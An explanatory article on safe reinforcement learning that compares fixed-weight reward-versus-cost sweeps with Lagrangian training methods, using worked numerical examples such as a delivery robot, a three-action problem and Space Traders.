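# Choosing the balance between reward and safety cost: weight sweeps at inference and Lagrangian methods in training

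## What does it mean to weigh reward against safety cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In many tasks the reward measures only part of what people care about, such as speed or completeness, and leaves out the damage done along the way. Safe reinforcement learning, which some authors call constrained reinforcement learning, adds a second signal, the safety cost, and requires the system to keep it low while earning reward. A single number, the weight on cost, can control the balance. If the weight is too low, the system largely ignores harm, and if it is too high, the system may do nothing useful. Developers can find the weight by trying many values or let a rule adjust it during training.

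### A delivery robot and its two signals

A robot carries parcels across a yard. At each time step it is in some state (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action, such as turning or accelerating. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the robot picks its action in each state. The rule may be random, so the same state can lead to different actions. The robot earns reward for fast progress towards the drop-off point, and the expected total reward under a policy is the policy's return, J_R(π). Parts of the yard are hazard zones where people work. Steps inside these zones are counted separately from reward, and the expected count is the policy's safety cost, J_C(π).

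This is close to Safety Gym, a standard test bed that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In its simulated environments, a robot must reach goals or press buttons in a cluttered space. The hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can move through freely, so a robot that learns from reward alone has no reason to go around them. By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

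The robot cannot observe its future totals when it acts, so many training methods learn a critic, which estimates the future reward or future cost that follows an action under a given policy. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) defines one such quantity for reward and another for cost. These estimates apply to a robot that keeps following the given policy. If a cost critic predicts four more hazard steps after a left turn, that prediction may be wrong for a robot that behaves differently from the next step onwards.

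### A limit on harm and a price for harm

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets it out, adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost and a limit d, the problem is:

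maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. Any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every feasible policy, however much reward it earns (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*).

It is easy to set the cost limit d on the wrong scale. Some work adds up cost over a whole episode, here one delivery. Other work discounts it, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit must be on the same scale as the total it bounds. Suppose a delivery takes 1,000 steps and the robot spends 25 of them in hazard zones, spread evenly. The episode total is 25, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted total is only about 2.5. A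 designer who wants to allow 25 steps but applies d = 25 to the discounted total has in effect allowed about 250.

The limit also applies to an average. A robot that spends 10 steps in hazard zones on every delivery has the same expected cost as one that makes nine clean deliveries and spends 100 steps there on the tenth. Ray and colleagues mention two stricter alternatives, which limit the probability of a large total cost or the average cost over the worst outcomes. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also sets a stricter limit, on the expected future cost after every history that the agent can reach, so easy deliveries cannot offset a high expected cost from a bad position.

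The weighted problem drops the limit and charges for cost instead:

maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), with λ ≥ 0

Here the weight λ is the amount of reward the robot must gain to justify one more unit of cost. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the test bed, illustrates the difference between ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer picks the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

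Some invented numbers for the delivery robot show how the two problems come apart. Suppose it has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 0.75 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the zones | 100 | 40 | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| Skirt the edges | 90 | 20 | 85 | 75 | 30 |
| Go the long way round | 60 | 5 | 58.75 | 56.25 | 45 |

With a limit of d = 20, the best policy is to skirt the edges, and any weight between 0.5 and 2 selects the same policy. Now suppose the operator doubles the reward for every delivery and leaves the yard unchanged. The returns become 200, 180 and 120. At the old weight of 0.75, cutting through the zones now scores best (170, against 165 for skirting the edges), and hazard steps double from 20 to 40. The constrained problem still has the same solution, because its limit on harm does not depend on the reward.

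A limit can also allow more hazard steps than a weight does. If the operator decides that 40 hazard steps are tolerable, the constrained problem lets the robot cut straight through. The weighted problem has no such threshold, so with the original reward and a weight of 0.75, the robot still skirts the edges and gives up 10 units of return for a reduction in cost that nobody requires. Ray and colleagues regard a limit as the natural form for a safety requirement because, beyond some point, lowering the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer.

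*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites the result that with the optimal multiplier, the weighted problem is equivalent to the constrained one, though how much a single weight can recover depends on the geometry of the attainable policies. In practice, nobody can calculate the right λ from the desired d alone, because the relation between them depends on the behaviour the robot learns at each weight, which is unknown until someone has trained it.

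### The trade-off frontier

Limiting safety cost and weighting it against return both select from the same set of policies, the trade-off frontier. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy has both higher return and lower cost. Suppose a fourth policy for the robot had a return of 55 and a cost of 30. Skirting the edges has a higher return and a lower cost, so a designer would have no reason to choose the fourth policy, however much or little they cared about hazard zones. The wider literature calls the frontier the Pareto front, and usually also excludes a policy when another is equal on one count and better on the other.

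Tightening the limit loses more return where the frontier is steeper. In the example, going from 40 hazard steps to 20 lowers the robot's return by 10 units, or half a unit per step avoided. Going from 20 to 5 lowers it by 30 units, or two per step. Spoor and colleagues use this slope to measure how restrictive a limit is, and they observe that practitioners often set the limit arbitrarily without looking at the slope. This somewhat weakens the claim that a limit is easier to choose than a weight, since a designer who sets d = 5 because it sounds careful also accepts an exchange rate between return and hazard steps, and may not know what it is.

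### Why harm gets its own signal

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty inside the reward function and never record cost separately. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues quote, provides a reasonable argument for this. It states that maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes, and if so, a separate cost is at most a convenience.

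The case for separation is mainly practical. A site manager can state a limit on hazard steps, an inspector can check it against logs, and either can change it without touching the definition of a good delivery. A penalty of 0.75 per step permits none of this directly. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot look up, before training, which penalty will meet the desired safety specification. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may yield an agent that learns nothing. They add that even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safety during training, which matters if the agent learns in a real yard. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both.

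Critics reply that a constraint only shifts the difficulty to the cost function, which somebody must still write. An error in that function produces an agent that is unsafe even though it meets its limit. If the yard's map omits a zone, the robot will record zero cost as it drives through that zone. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. This fairly answers the charge that constraints compete with learning from people, but designers must still get the cost right. A separate cost signal helps chiefly because people can inspect it.

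### The same problem in a language model

For a language model, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, helpfulness is the reward and harmfulness is the cost. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the full answer ranks higher for helpfulness while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Their cost score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, whereas the robot's hazard count never falls below zero. They first required every answer to score zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average score instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback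 with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that such a limit carries no probabilistic guarantee of safety, and adds a test on held-out data that the trained model must pass. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score an answer by its reward minus λ times its cost, write the limit as τ where others write d, and describe the best λ as a "shadow price for harmfulness".

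### When the weight is set, and two kinds of sweep

Developers can set the weight before training and keep it fixed. They can also use the Lagrangian method, as Dai and colleagues do, in which a rule raises the weight during training while the policy's safety cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while the cost is below the limit. Or they can wait until training is over, a period called inference time, and change only how the system chooses among actions or answers, keeping its parameters frozen, as Chittepu and colleagues do.

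The balance between reward and safety cost is faster to revise when it is set at inference than when it is fixed in training. Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *The Operable Pareto Front*, using a simulated fleet of drones that trades computing delay against energy. Their frozen model takes the desired trade-off as an input, so a new setting took a single run of 0.41 seconds, while training a fresh policy for one new weighting took 988 seconds and two million simulated steps. Lagrangian policies, each trained for one energy budget, tracked their budgets more closely than the frozen model did (an error of 0.107 against 0.178), but they existed only for the three budgets used in training. Energy use is not a measure of harm, but an energy budget has the same mathematical form as a limit on safety cost.

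In a weight sweep, researchers try a list of weights and record the return and cost of each. The term covers two different procedures. Spoor and colleagues ran a retrained sweep. For each of eight simulated tasks, they trained a separate policy at each of 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Together with their other comparisons, this took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor-core time. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, ran an inference-time sweep on Pinterest's recommender system. They trained one model to predict two kinds of user engagement separately, then varied the weight between the two predictions without retraining. Neither of their objectives is a safety cost, but a safety sweep on a frozen system would follow the same procedure.

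In a retrained sweep, each policy gathers experience under its own weight, so the curve approximates the trade-offs that the task and the training algorithm together allow. An inference-time sweep changes only the weight, so its curve is also limited by what the frozen components learned in training. If the delivery robot's critics were trained on a policy that always cut through the hazard zones, their estimates for the longer route may be inaccurate, and raising the weight on cost will not correct them. A poor curve from a frozen system is therefore weak evidence that the task allows nothing better. A frozen system may also be unable to reach the points on a good curve from a retrained sweep.

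Sweeping the weight while the models stay frozen suits the Pinterest system better than it would suit the robot. Zhou and colleagues treat each request as a single decision with no later steps, so their predictions do not depend on how the system acts afterwards. The robot's critics depend on its later actions, which change with the weight, so their estimates of future cost would be for a policy the robot no longer follows.

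## With one cost limit, which trade-offs can a weight sweep find?

Retraining at every weight avoids out-of-date critics. But even if training found the best policy for each weight, the sweep could still miss the highest-reward policy within the cost limit. This can happen because of the shape of the set of attainable trade-offs, and a problem with three actions is enough to show it.

### Three actions and a limit of 6

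Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode, under a cost limit of d = 6.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 5 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 |

Fast exceeds the cost limit, so an agent that must always take the same action does best with middle, which earns 4. An agent that may randomise can do better by playing fast with probability 0.6 and safe otherwise, which makes its expected reward and expected cost both 6. No policy within the limit earns more. No action's reward exceeds its cost, so a policy's expected reward cannot exceed its expected cost, which can be at most 6.

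A sweep over five weights gives these weighted scores.

| Weight λ | Safe | Middle | Fast | Fast 60%, safe 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 | −10 | −6 |

Fast scores highest at every weight below 1, and safe at every weight above 1. Middle never scores highest, since it beats safe only when λ is below 0.8 and beats fast only when λ is above 1.2. Away from λ = 1, the sweep therefore finds only fast, which breaks the limit, and safe, which earns nothing. However many weights it tries there, its best feasible return is 0, although middle would earn 4 and a randomized policy could earn 6 within the limit.

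### Why the attainable trade-offs form a convex set

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. In the three-action problem, a random policy's cost and return are averages of the actions' costs and rewards, weighted by each action's probability. The attainable points therefore fill a triangle with the three actions at its corners. The triangle is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

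The same result is less obvious for a robot that makes thousands of decisions, because its early choices affect which states it meets later. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a two-decision example where the return contains the product of the two action probabilities, so the return is not linear in the policy's action probabilities.

It is, however, linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a policy π, the discounted frequency of action a in state s is:

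μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

If r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the expected reward and cost of taking that action in that state, then:

J_R(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)  and  J_C(π) = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a)

with both sums running over all states and actions. Not every list of frequencies is possible. The time the agent spends in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow arriving from other states and from the state itself. These conditions are linear equations. Together with the requirement that no frequency is negative, they define a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. As Grand-Clément shows, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state.

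Since cost and return are both linear in the frequencies, the attainable pairs form a convex polygon, and each of its corners is the cost and return of some deterministic policy. The trade-off frontier is the polygon's upper-left boundary. This result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that reward and cost come from the same environment. Grand-Clément gives a counterexample in which the two objectives have different transition probabilities, as they might if a designer measured reward in one simulator and cost in another. In that example, policies that look only at the current state attain a non-convex set of pairs, and the agent must also use its history to reach the missing points.

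### What each weight selects

All points with the same weighted score k lie on the line J_R = k + λJ_C, which has slope λ. Maximising the score means sliding this line upwards as far as it can go while still touching the polygon. For most slopes, it then touches the polygon at a single corner, but if its slope matches that of an edge, it touches the whole edge. A line that touches a convex set in this way is called a supporting line.

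In the example, the upper edge is a straight line from safe to fast with slope 1. At a cost of 5, the edge has a return of 5, while middle has a return of only 4. Middle is therefore a corner on the lower side of the triangle, so no line with a non-negative slope touches it last.

Roijers and colleagues state the general result that linear weights recover only the policies on the convex hull, which they define as those that are best for at least one weight. For every weight, some deterministic policy is among the best. They describe a mine owner with three possible sites, two with one mineral each and a third with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it serves both kinds of client, but it would not be the most valuable site at any pair of mineral prices.

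How much this matters depends on whether the agent may randomise. If it may not, middle is on the trade-off frontier, and the sweep misses a policy that some operators would want. If it may, playing fast 45% of the time gives a return of 4.5 at a cost of 4.5, a higher return and a lower cost than middle. Roijers and colleagues prove that mixtures of the hull policies reach the whole frontier when random policies are allowed. The sweep finds these hull policies but not their mixtures.

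A sweep also has a useful regularity, which is that cost never rises as λ rises. Let π be a best policy at weight λ and π′ a best policy at a larger weight λ′. Then:

J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) ≥ J_R(π′) − λJ_C(π′)

J_R(π′) − λ′J_C(π′) ≥ J_R(π) − λ′J_C(π)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the returns gives (λ′ − λ)(J_C(π) − J_C(π′)) ≥ 0, so the safety cost of π′ is no higher than that of π. The first line then implies that the return of π′ is no higher either.

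The proof does not use convexity, so it holds for any set of policies as long as the maximisation is exact. If cost rises with the weight in a real retrained sweep, either training did not find the maximum at some weight or the measurements are noisy. Because cost should never rise with the weight, a developer can repeatedly halve the interval between a weight that breaks the limit and one that meets it, instead of trying a long list of weights. In the example, this search converges to λ = 1, where the best policy switches from fast to safe.

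Grand-Clément proves that a maximiser is on the frontier whenever both objectives have positive weight, but the guarantee is weaker at the λ = 0 end of the sweep, where cost has zero weight. If two routes are equally quick and only one crosses a hazard zone, they score the same at λ = 0, so the sweep may return the hazardous one. A tiny positive weight on cost makes the safer route score higher.

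### Why the right weight can still give the wrong policy

It may seem that the developer only has to find λ = 1 exactly. There is a real theorem behind this hope. For any weight, define the dual function:

g(λ) = max over π of [J_R(π) + λ(d − J_C(π))]

For any feasible policy, the term in λ is zero or positive, so g(λ) at each weight in a sweep is an upper bound on that policy's return. In the example, g(λ) is the largest of 6λ, 4 + λ and 10 − 4λ. It equals 8 at λ = 0.5, 6.4 at 0.9, 6 at 1 and 6.6 at 1.1. The minimum is 6, which equals the return of the 60% mixture.

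This agreement between the lowest bound and the best feasible return is called strong duality. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, state that it holds for constrained Markov decision processes whenever some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. It depends on letting the agent randomise between actions. If the agent had to commit to one action, the best feasible return would be 4, but the lowest bound would still be 6.

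A developer who has tried only the weights 0.9 and 1.1 can use the bound to conclude that no feasible policy earns more than 6.4. The best feasible policy in the sweep earns 0, so the developer may be missing out on most of that 6.4.

But strong duality concerns the problem's optimal value, and the developer needs a policy. At λ = 1, an agent that plays fast with probability p and safe otherwise scores 10p − 10p = 0 for every p. Always playing safe, the 60% mixture and always playing fast therefore tie for the best score, although always playing fast has a cost of 10. The weighted problem at λ = 1 does not include the limit of 6, so solving it cannot single out the mixture that meets the limit exactly.

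Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the mistaken belief that the optimal multiplier is enough to solve the constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". Fixing the weight turns the constrained problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. But it is easy to construct constrained problems whose only optimal policy is random. Solving the weighted problem therefore does not typically solve the constrained one, even with the optimal multipliers. The random policy is also optimal for the weighted problem at the optimal multiplier, but it ties with other policies and a standard solver does not favor it.

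Ding and colleagues likewise call it defective to fix the multiplier, "even the optimal one", and treat the result as a standard problem. One of their examples has two states, left and right, and replaces cost with a utility whose expected total must be at least zero. In the left state, the agent can stay, for a reward and utility of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a utility of −1. In the right state, every action gives a reward of 1 and a utility of 1. In the simplest case, only the first step counts and the agent starts on the left with probability ρ. If ρ is strictly between one half and 1, the unique best policy that meets the constraint is random. In the left state, it stays with probability (2ρ − 1)/ρ, which is two thirds when ρ = 0.75.

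No fixed weight on utility singles out that policy. Below a weight of 1, moving is better, and above 1, staying is better. At exactly 1, the reward and the lost utility cancel, so every probability of moving is equally good. The best policy also depends on where the agent tends to start, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process a single policy can be best from every starting state. With ρ = 0.6, the agent should stay only one time in three, because it starts more often in the right state, which makes up for the utility lost by moving.

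A fixed weight can work in some cases. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that when the limit is close to the lowest or highest attainable value, one of the two signals dominates and a fixed weight comes close to the right answer. In the three-action problem, any weight above 1 solves the case d = 0, and any weight below 1 solves the case d = 10. A fixed weight also works when the limit falls on a corner of the frontier, as it did for the delivery robot that skirts the edges of the hazard zones at a cost of exactly 20. In language models, a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the base model's outputs, breaks the tie by making the best policy itself random.

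This is consistent with Grand-Clément's proof that when the attainable set is a polytope, every policy on the frontier maximises the weighted score for some positive weights. A policy on the edge between two corners ties with every other policy on that edge, so the weight alone cannot pick it out.

### A large enough weight always meets a single limit

In a problem with finitely many states and actions and one cost limit, every sufficiently large weight produces a feasible policy if one exists. This guarantee assumes that the developer can solve the weighted problem exactly.

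To prove it, suppose first that some policy π₀ meets the limit with slack ξ, so its cost is d − ξ. Let R_max be the highest return of any policy. At a positive weight λ, a policy that breaks the limit scores less than R_max − λd, while π₀ scores J_R(π₀) − λ(d − ξ). Once λ reaches (R_max − J_R(π₀))/ξ, π₀ outscores every policy that breaks the limit, so the best policy must meet it. In the example, the safe policy has a slack of 6 and a return of 0, so a weight of 10/6, or about 1.67, is sufficient, though any weight above 1 is enough.

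If no policy has slack, the lowest attainable cost is exactly d. In this case the proof works only if the problem is finite. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, so the lowest cost among those that break the limit exceeds d by a fixed gap. If the weight is larger than the range of returns divided by that gap, none of those policies can be best. Any randomized policy that is best at such a weight is a mixture of deterministic policies that are also best, so it meets the limit too.

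In a continuous problem without slack, the guarantee can fail. Suppose a vehicle can choose any speed, its return is the square root of its cost, and the limit is 0. The optimal speed at weight λ then has cost 1/(4λ²), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches 0. The guarantee also covers only one limit. With several, there may be no fixed weights that satisfy them all.

According to Ding and colleagues, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference in return between the best feasible policy and π₀, divided by the slack of π₀, so the sweep doesn't need to go any higher than that. With safe as π₀, this bound is 6/6 = 1, which is exactly the optimal multiplier. The best feasible return is unknown in advance, but the developer can use any upper bound on it instead.

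A feasible policy found this way may be a poor one. The best feasible policy lies on the edge between two neighbouring corners, and the optimal multiplier is the slope of that edge. The best feasible corner returns less than this policy by the optimal multiplier times the unused part of the cost limit. In the example, the safe policy leaves all 6 units unused at a slope of 1, so it loses 6 units of return. For the delivery robot with a limit of 30 hazard steps, skirting the edges leaves 10 steps unused at a slope of 0.5, so it loses only 5 on a return of 90.

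Large problems may often resemble the robot more than the three-action example. Ten states with four actions each allow more than a million deterministic policies, and if many of them lie along the frontier, the gaps between corners are small. But a large problem can still have a wide gap, for example when the task has one risky shortcut and one long detour.

### Randomising between two neighbouring policies

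A developer can fill the gap by randomising between the sweep policies on either side of the limit. Call their costs C_low and C_high. At the start of each episode, the agent follows the costlier policy with probability:

p = (d − C_low) / (C_high − C_low)

and the cheaper one otherwise. In the example, p = 6/10, which gives the optimal return of 6.

The two policies must be adjacent on the frontier, as Roijers and colleagues note, because the line between more distant ones passes below it. With a cost limit of 30, the delivery robot can choose at random, with equal probability, between cutting through the zones and skirting their edges, for an average return of 95. If it mixed cutting through with the long way round, it would earn about 88.6 at the same average cost, less than it gets by skirting the edges every time at a cost of 20.

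The policies are also easy to mix wrongly. Suppose the fast route passes through two gates, and all of its cost of 10 arises beyond the second. Choosing the fast policy with probability 0.6 at the start of each episode gives an expected cost of 6. If the two policies' action probabilities are averaged instead, the agent goes through each gate with probability 0.6, so it passes both only 36% of the time and the expected cost is 3.6. The correct average weights each policy's choice by how often that policy reaches the state. The safe policy never reaches the second gate, so the combined policy should pass the first gate with probability 0.6 and the second with certainty. According to Moskovitz and colleagues, averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not work either, so it is simplest to keep both networks and choose between them at the start of each episode.

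*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives a richer example called Space Traders. A ship carries cargo to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect path, which is slow but always succeeds; a direct path, which is quicker but exposed to pirates; or a teleporter, which is instant but fails 15% of the time. The aim is to minimise travel time while succeeding on at least 88% of trips, so if the cost is the chance of failure, its limit is 12%. Four of the nine deterministic policies matter most here.

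| Outward leg, return leg | Chance of failure | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, indirect | 0% | 22 |
| Direct, indirect | 10% | 14.5 |
| Teleport, indirect | 15% | 8.5 |
| Teleport, teleport | 27.75% | 0 |

The best deterministic policy within the limit is direct then indirect, but a weight sweep returns only the other three policies in the table. Of those three, only the slowest is within the limit. If the ship chooses teleport then indirect on 65% of trips and indirect both ways on the rest, it fails 9.75% of the time and takes 13.225 on average, so it is both safer and faster than direct then indirect. Raising the 65% to 80% uses up the whole limit and lowers the mean time to 11.2.

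Mixing meets the limit only on average. In the three-action problem, 60% of episodes carry a cost of 10 and the other 40% carry none. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit represents. A factory with a yearly pollution limit can reasonably release more on some days than on others. But if the limit is the most that one person can safely absorb in one episode, and each episode affects a different person, mixing harms 60% of them.

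Vamplew and colleagues make the same distinction between problems where the mean over many episodes matters and problems where each episode matters. They give medical treatment as an example of the second kind, because a patient goes through it once. Roijers and colleagues say that using a coin toss to choose a patient's treatment may itself be inappropriate.

A fixed rotation can replace the coin toss. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White in which one action always earns (3, 0) on two objectives, another earns (0, 3) and a third earns (1, 1). Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third on both objectives whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Similarly, an agent with a cost limit of 6 could repeatedly play fast for three episodes and then safe for two. Its cost would average 6 over every five episodes, though three of the five would still cost 10 each.

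If the operator rules out both mixing and rotation, the target is the best single deterministic policy, which may lie off the hull, where no weight reaches it. Checking the limit at each decision does not reliably find it either. In Space Traders, Vamplew and colleagues consider an agent that discards any action whose expected chance of success is below 88% and takes the quickest of the rest. On the return leg, it rejects the teleporter and chooses the direct path, which succeeds 90% of the time. That uses up most of the allowed risk, so the agent has to take the indirect path on the way out. The resulting policy has a 10% chance of failure and a mean time of 19.9. Taking the direct path out and the indirect path back would have carried the same risk, with a mean time of 14.5.

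## How do Lagrangian methods find the weight during training?

In the three-action problem, a weight sweep returned only the fast action, which breaks the limit of 6, and the safe action, which earns no reward. A Lagrangian method starts with the limit instead of a list of weights. It trains a single policy and adjusts the weight, now called the multiplier, throughout training.

### From a limit to an update rule

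The Lagrangian of a policy π at multiplier λ is its return minus a charge for exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Imagine an opponent who picks λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If π exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L down without bound by raising λ. If π meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the best feasible policy, so maximising over π after this worst case is the constrained problem itself. Lagrangian methods swap the order:

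min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

The inner maximum is the dual function g(λ). For a fixed λ it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the outer problem has only one number to choose. Each policy contributes a straight line in λ with slope d − J_C(π), and g(λ) is the highest of these lines at each point, so g is convex. Its slope at λ is d minus the cost of the best policy there. A step downhill is then:

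λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. Many authors call this rule dual ascent because they minimise the negative return. This flips the sign of the dual function, so the same step increases it.

*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, a measured cost of 50 and a learning rate of 0.035. A plain gradient step would raise the weight λ by 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875. SafePO uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step is only about 0.035 whether the cost is 50 or 500.

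### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

The most common version builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. One round of PPO-Lagrangian goes as follows.

1. The agent runs the current policy for a number of episodes and records reward and cost at every step.
2. The algorithm fits two critics to this data, one for future reward and one for future cost.
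3. For each action taken, it estimates a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, which are the extra reward and extra cost of that action compared with the policy's average in the same state. It combines them as (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
4. PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. It stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, 20% in SafePO's settings.
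5. The algorithm compares the average episode cost with the limit and updates λ once.

If an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, its combined advantage at λ = 0.875 is about 0.67, so training makes the policy take that action more often. At λ = 2, the combined advantage is about −0.33, so training makes the action less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, do this because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large changes in the policy's parameters and destabilise learning. They train separate critics for reward and cost because a single critic trained on the combined signal, as in earlier work, goes out of date whenever λ changes, and λ may change quickly.

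In each round, the policy gets many small updates and the multiplier gets one. Some implementations, including SafePO's, update the multiplier first. Convergence proofs have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, because the multiplier's update rule assumes that the policy is close to the best one for the current λ. But as Stooke and colleagues point out, a slow multiplier means the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

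### What the zero-duality-gap theorem proves

Swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum can change the answer, and the difference is called the duality gap. In the previous section's example, the gap was 2 when the agent had to commit to one action. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero even with continuous states and actions, although the return is not a concave function of the policy. They assume that the reward and cost signals are bounded, that some policy meets every limit with slack, and that the agent may use any random policy.

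Their proof uses P(d), the best return attainable under a limit d. As in the finite case, averaging the state and action frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third, whose return and cost are the averages of theirs. P is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch its graph at d and lie on or above it everywhere else. If λ* is the slope of that line, no policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds P(d), so the lowest bound equals the best feasible return. The slack ensures that the line isn't vertical. Without slack, there may be no finite λ*, as with the vehicle whose return was the square root of its cost and whose limit was 0.

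A neural network cannot represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues assume only that it can come within ε of any policy's action probabilities in every state. They show that the frequencies of states and actions then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the loss from using a network shrinks with ε. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is large when the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities can become an error of 0.1 in the frequencies.

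Even at the optimal multiplier, a policy that breaks the limit can tie with the best feasible one, as always playing fast did in the three-action problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is therefore too optimistic about the policy a run ends with when it concludes from the theorem that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. Because of such ties, Li, Guan and colleagues (2021) require more than a small duality gap in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*. They count a policy as nearly optimal only if its return is within ε of the best and its total violation is at most ε.

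The theorem also does not cover how quickly the method converges. According to Li and colleagues, when training alternates between policy and multiplier updates in the standard way, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates. Their method, which smooths the dual function and adds momentum to the multiplier, needs only about ten times as many, but it still returns an average of the policies from the whole run.

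### Why the average can be right when the last policy is wrong

The three-action problem shows why so many results are about averages. Suppose λ starts at 0.1, η = 0.1, and the agent finds the exact best action at each step.

| Step | λ | Best action | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Fast | 10 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Fast | 10 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Fast | 10 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | Safe | 0 | −0.6 |
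| 5 | 0.7 | Fast | 10 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | Safe | 0 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 0.5 | Fast | 10 | +0.4 |

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat forever. Training selects the fast policy in three of these five steps, so the average over a cycle is the optimal 60% mixture, with a cost of 6 and a return of 6. But whenever the developer stops, the last policy is either fast or safe.

The average cost meets the limit in the long run because each update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d). After K updates, the average excess over the limit is therefore at most the total rise in λ divided by ηK, which goes to zero as K grows if λ stays bounded. Researchers call this average-iterate convergence. In last-iterate convergence, the current policy and multiplier approach the solution.

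Averaging results across training runs can also hide the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several random seeds, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The final network would have had only one of these two behaviors.

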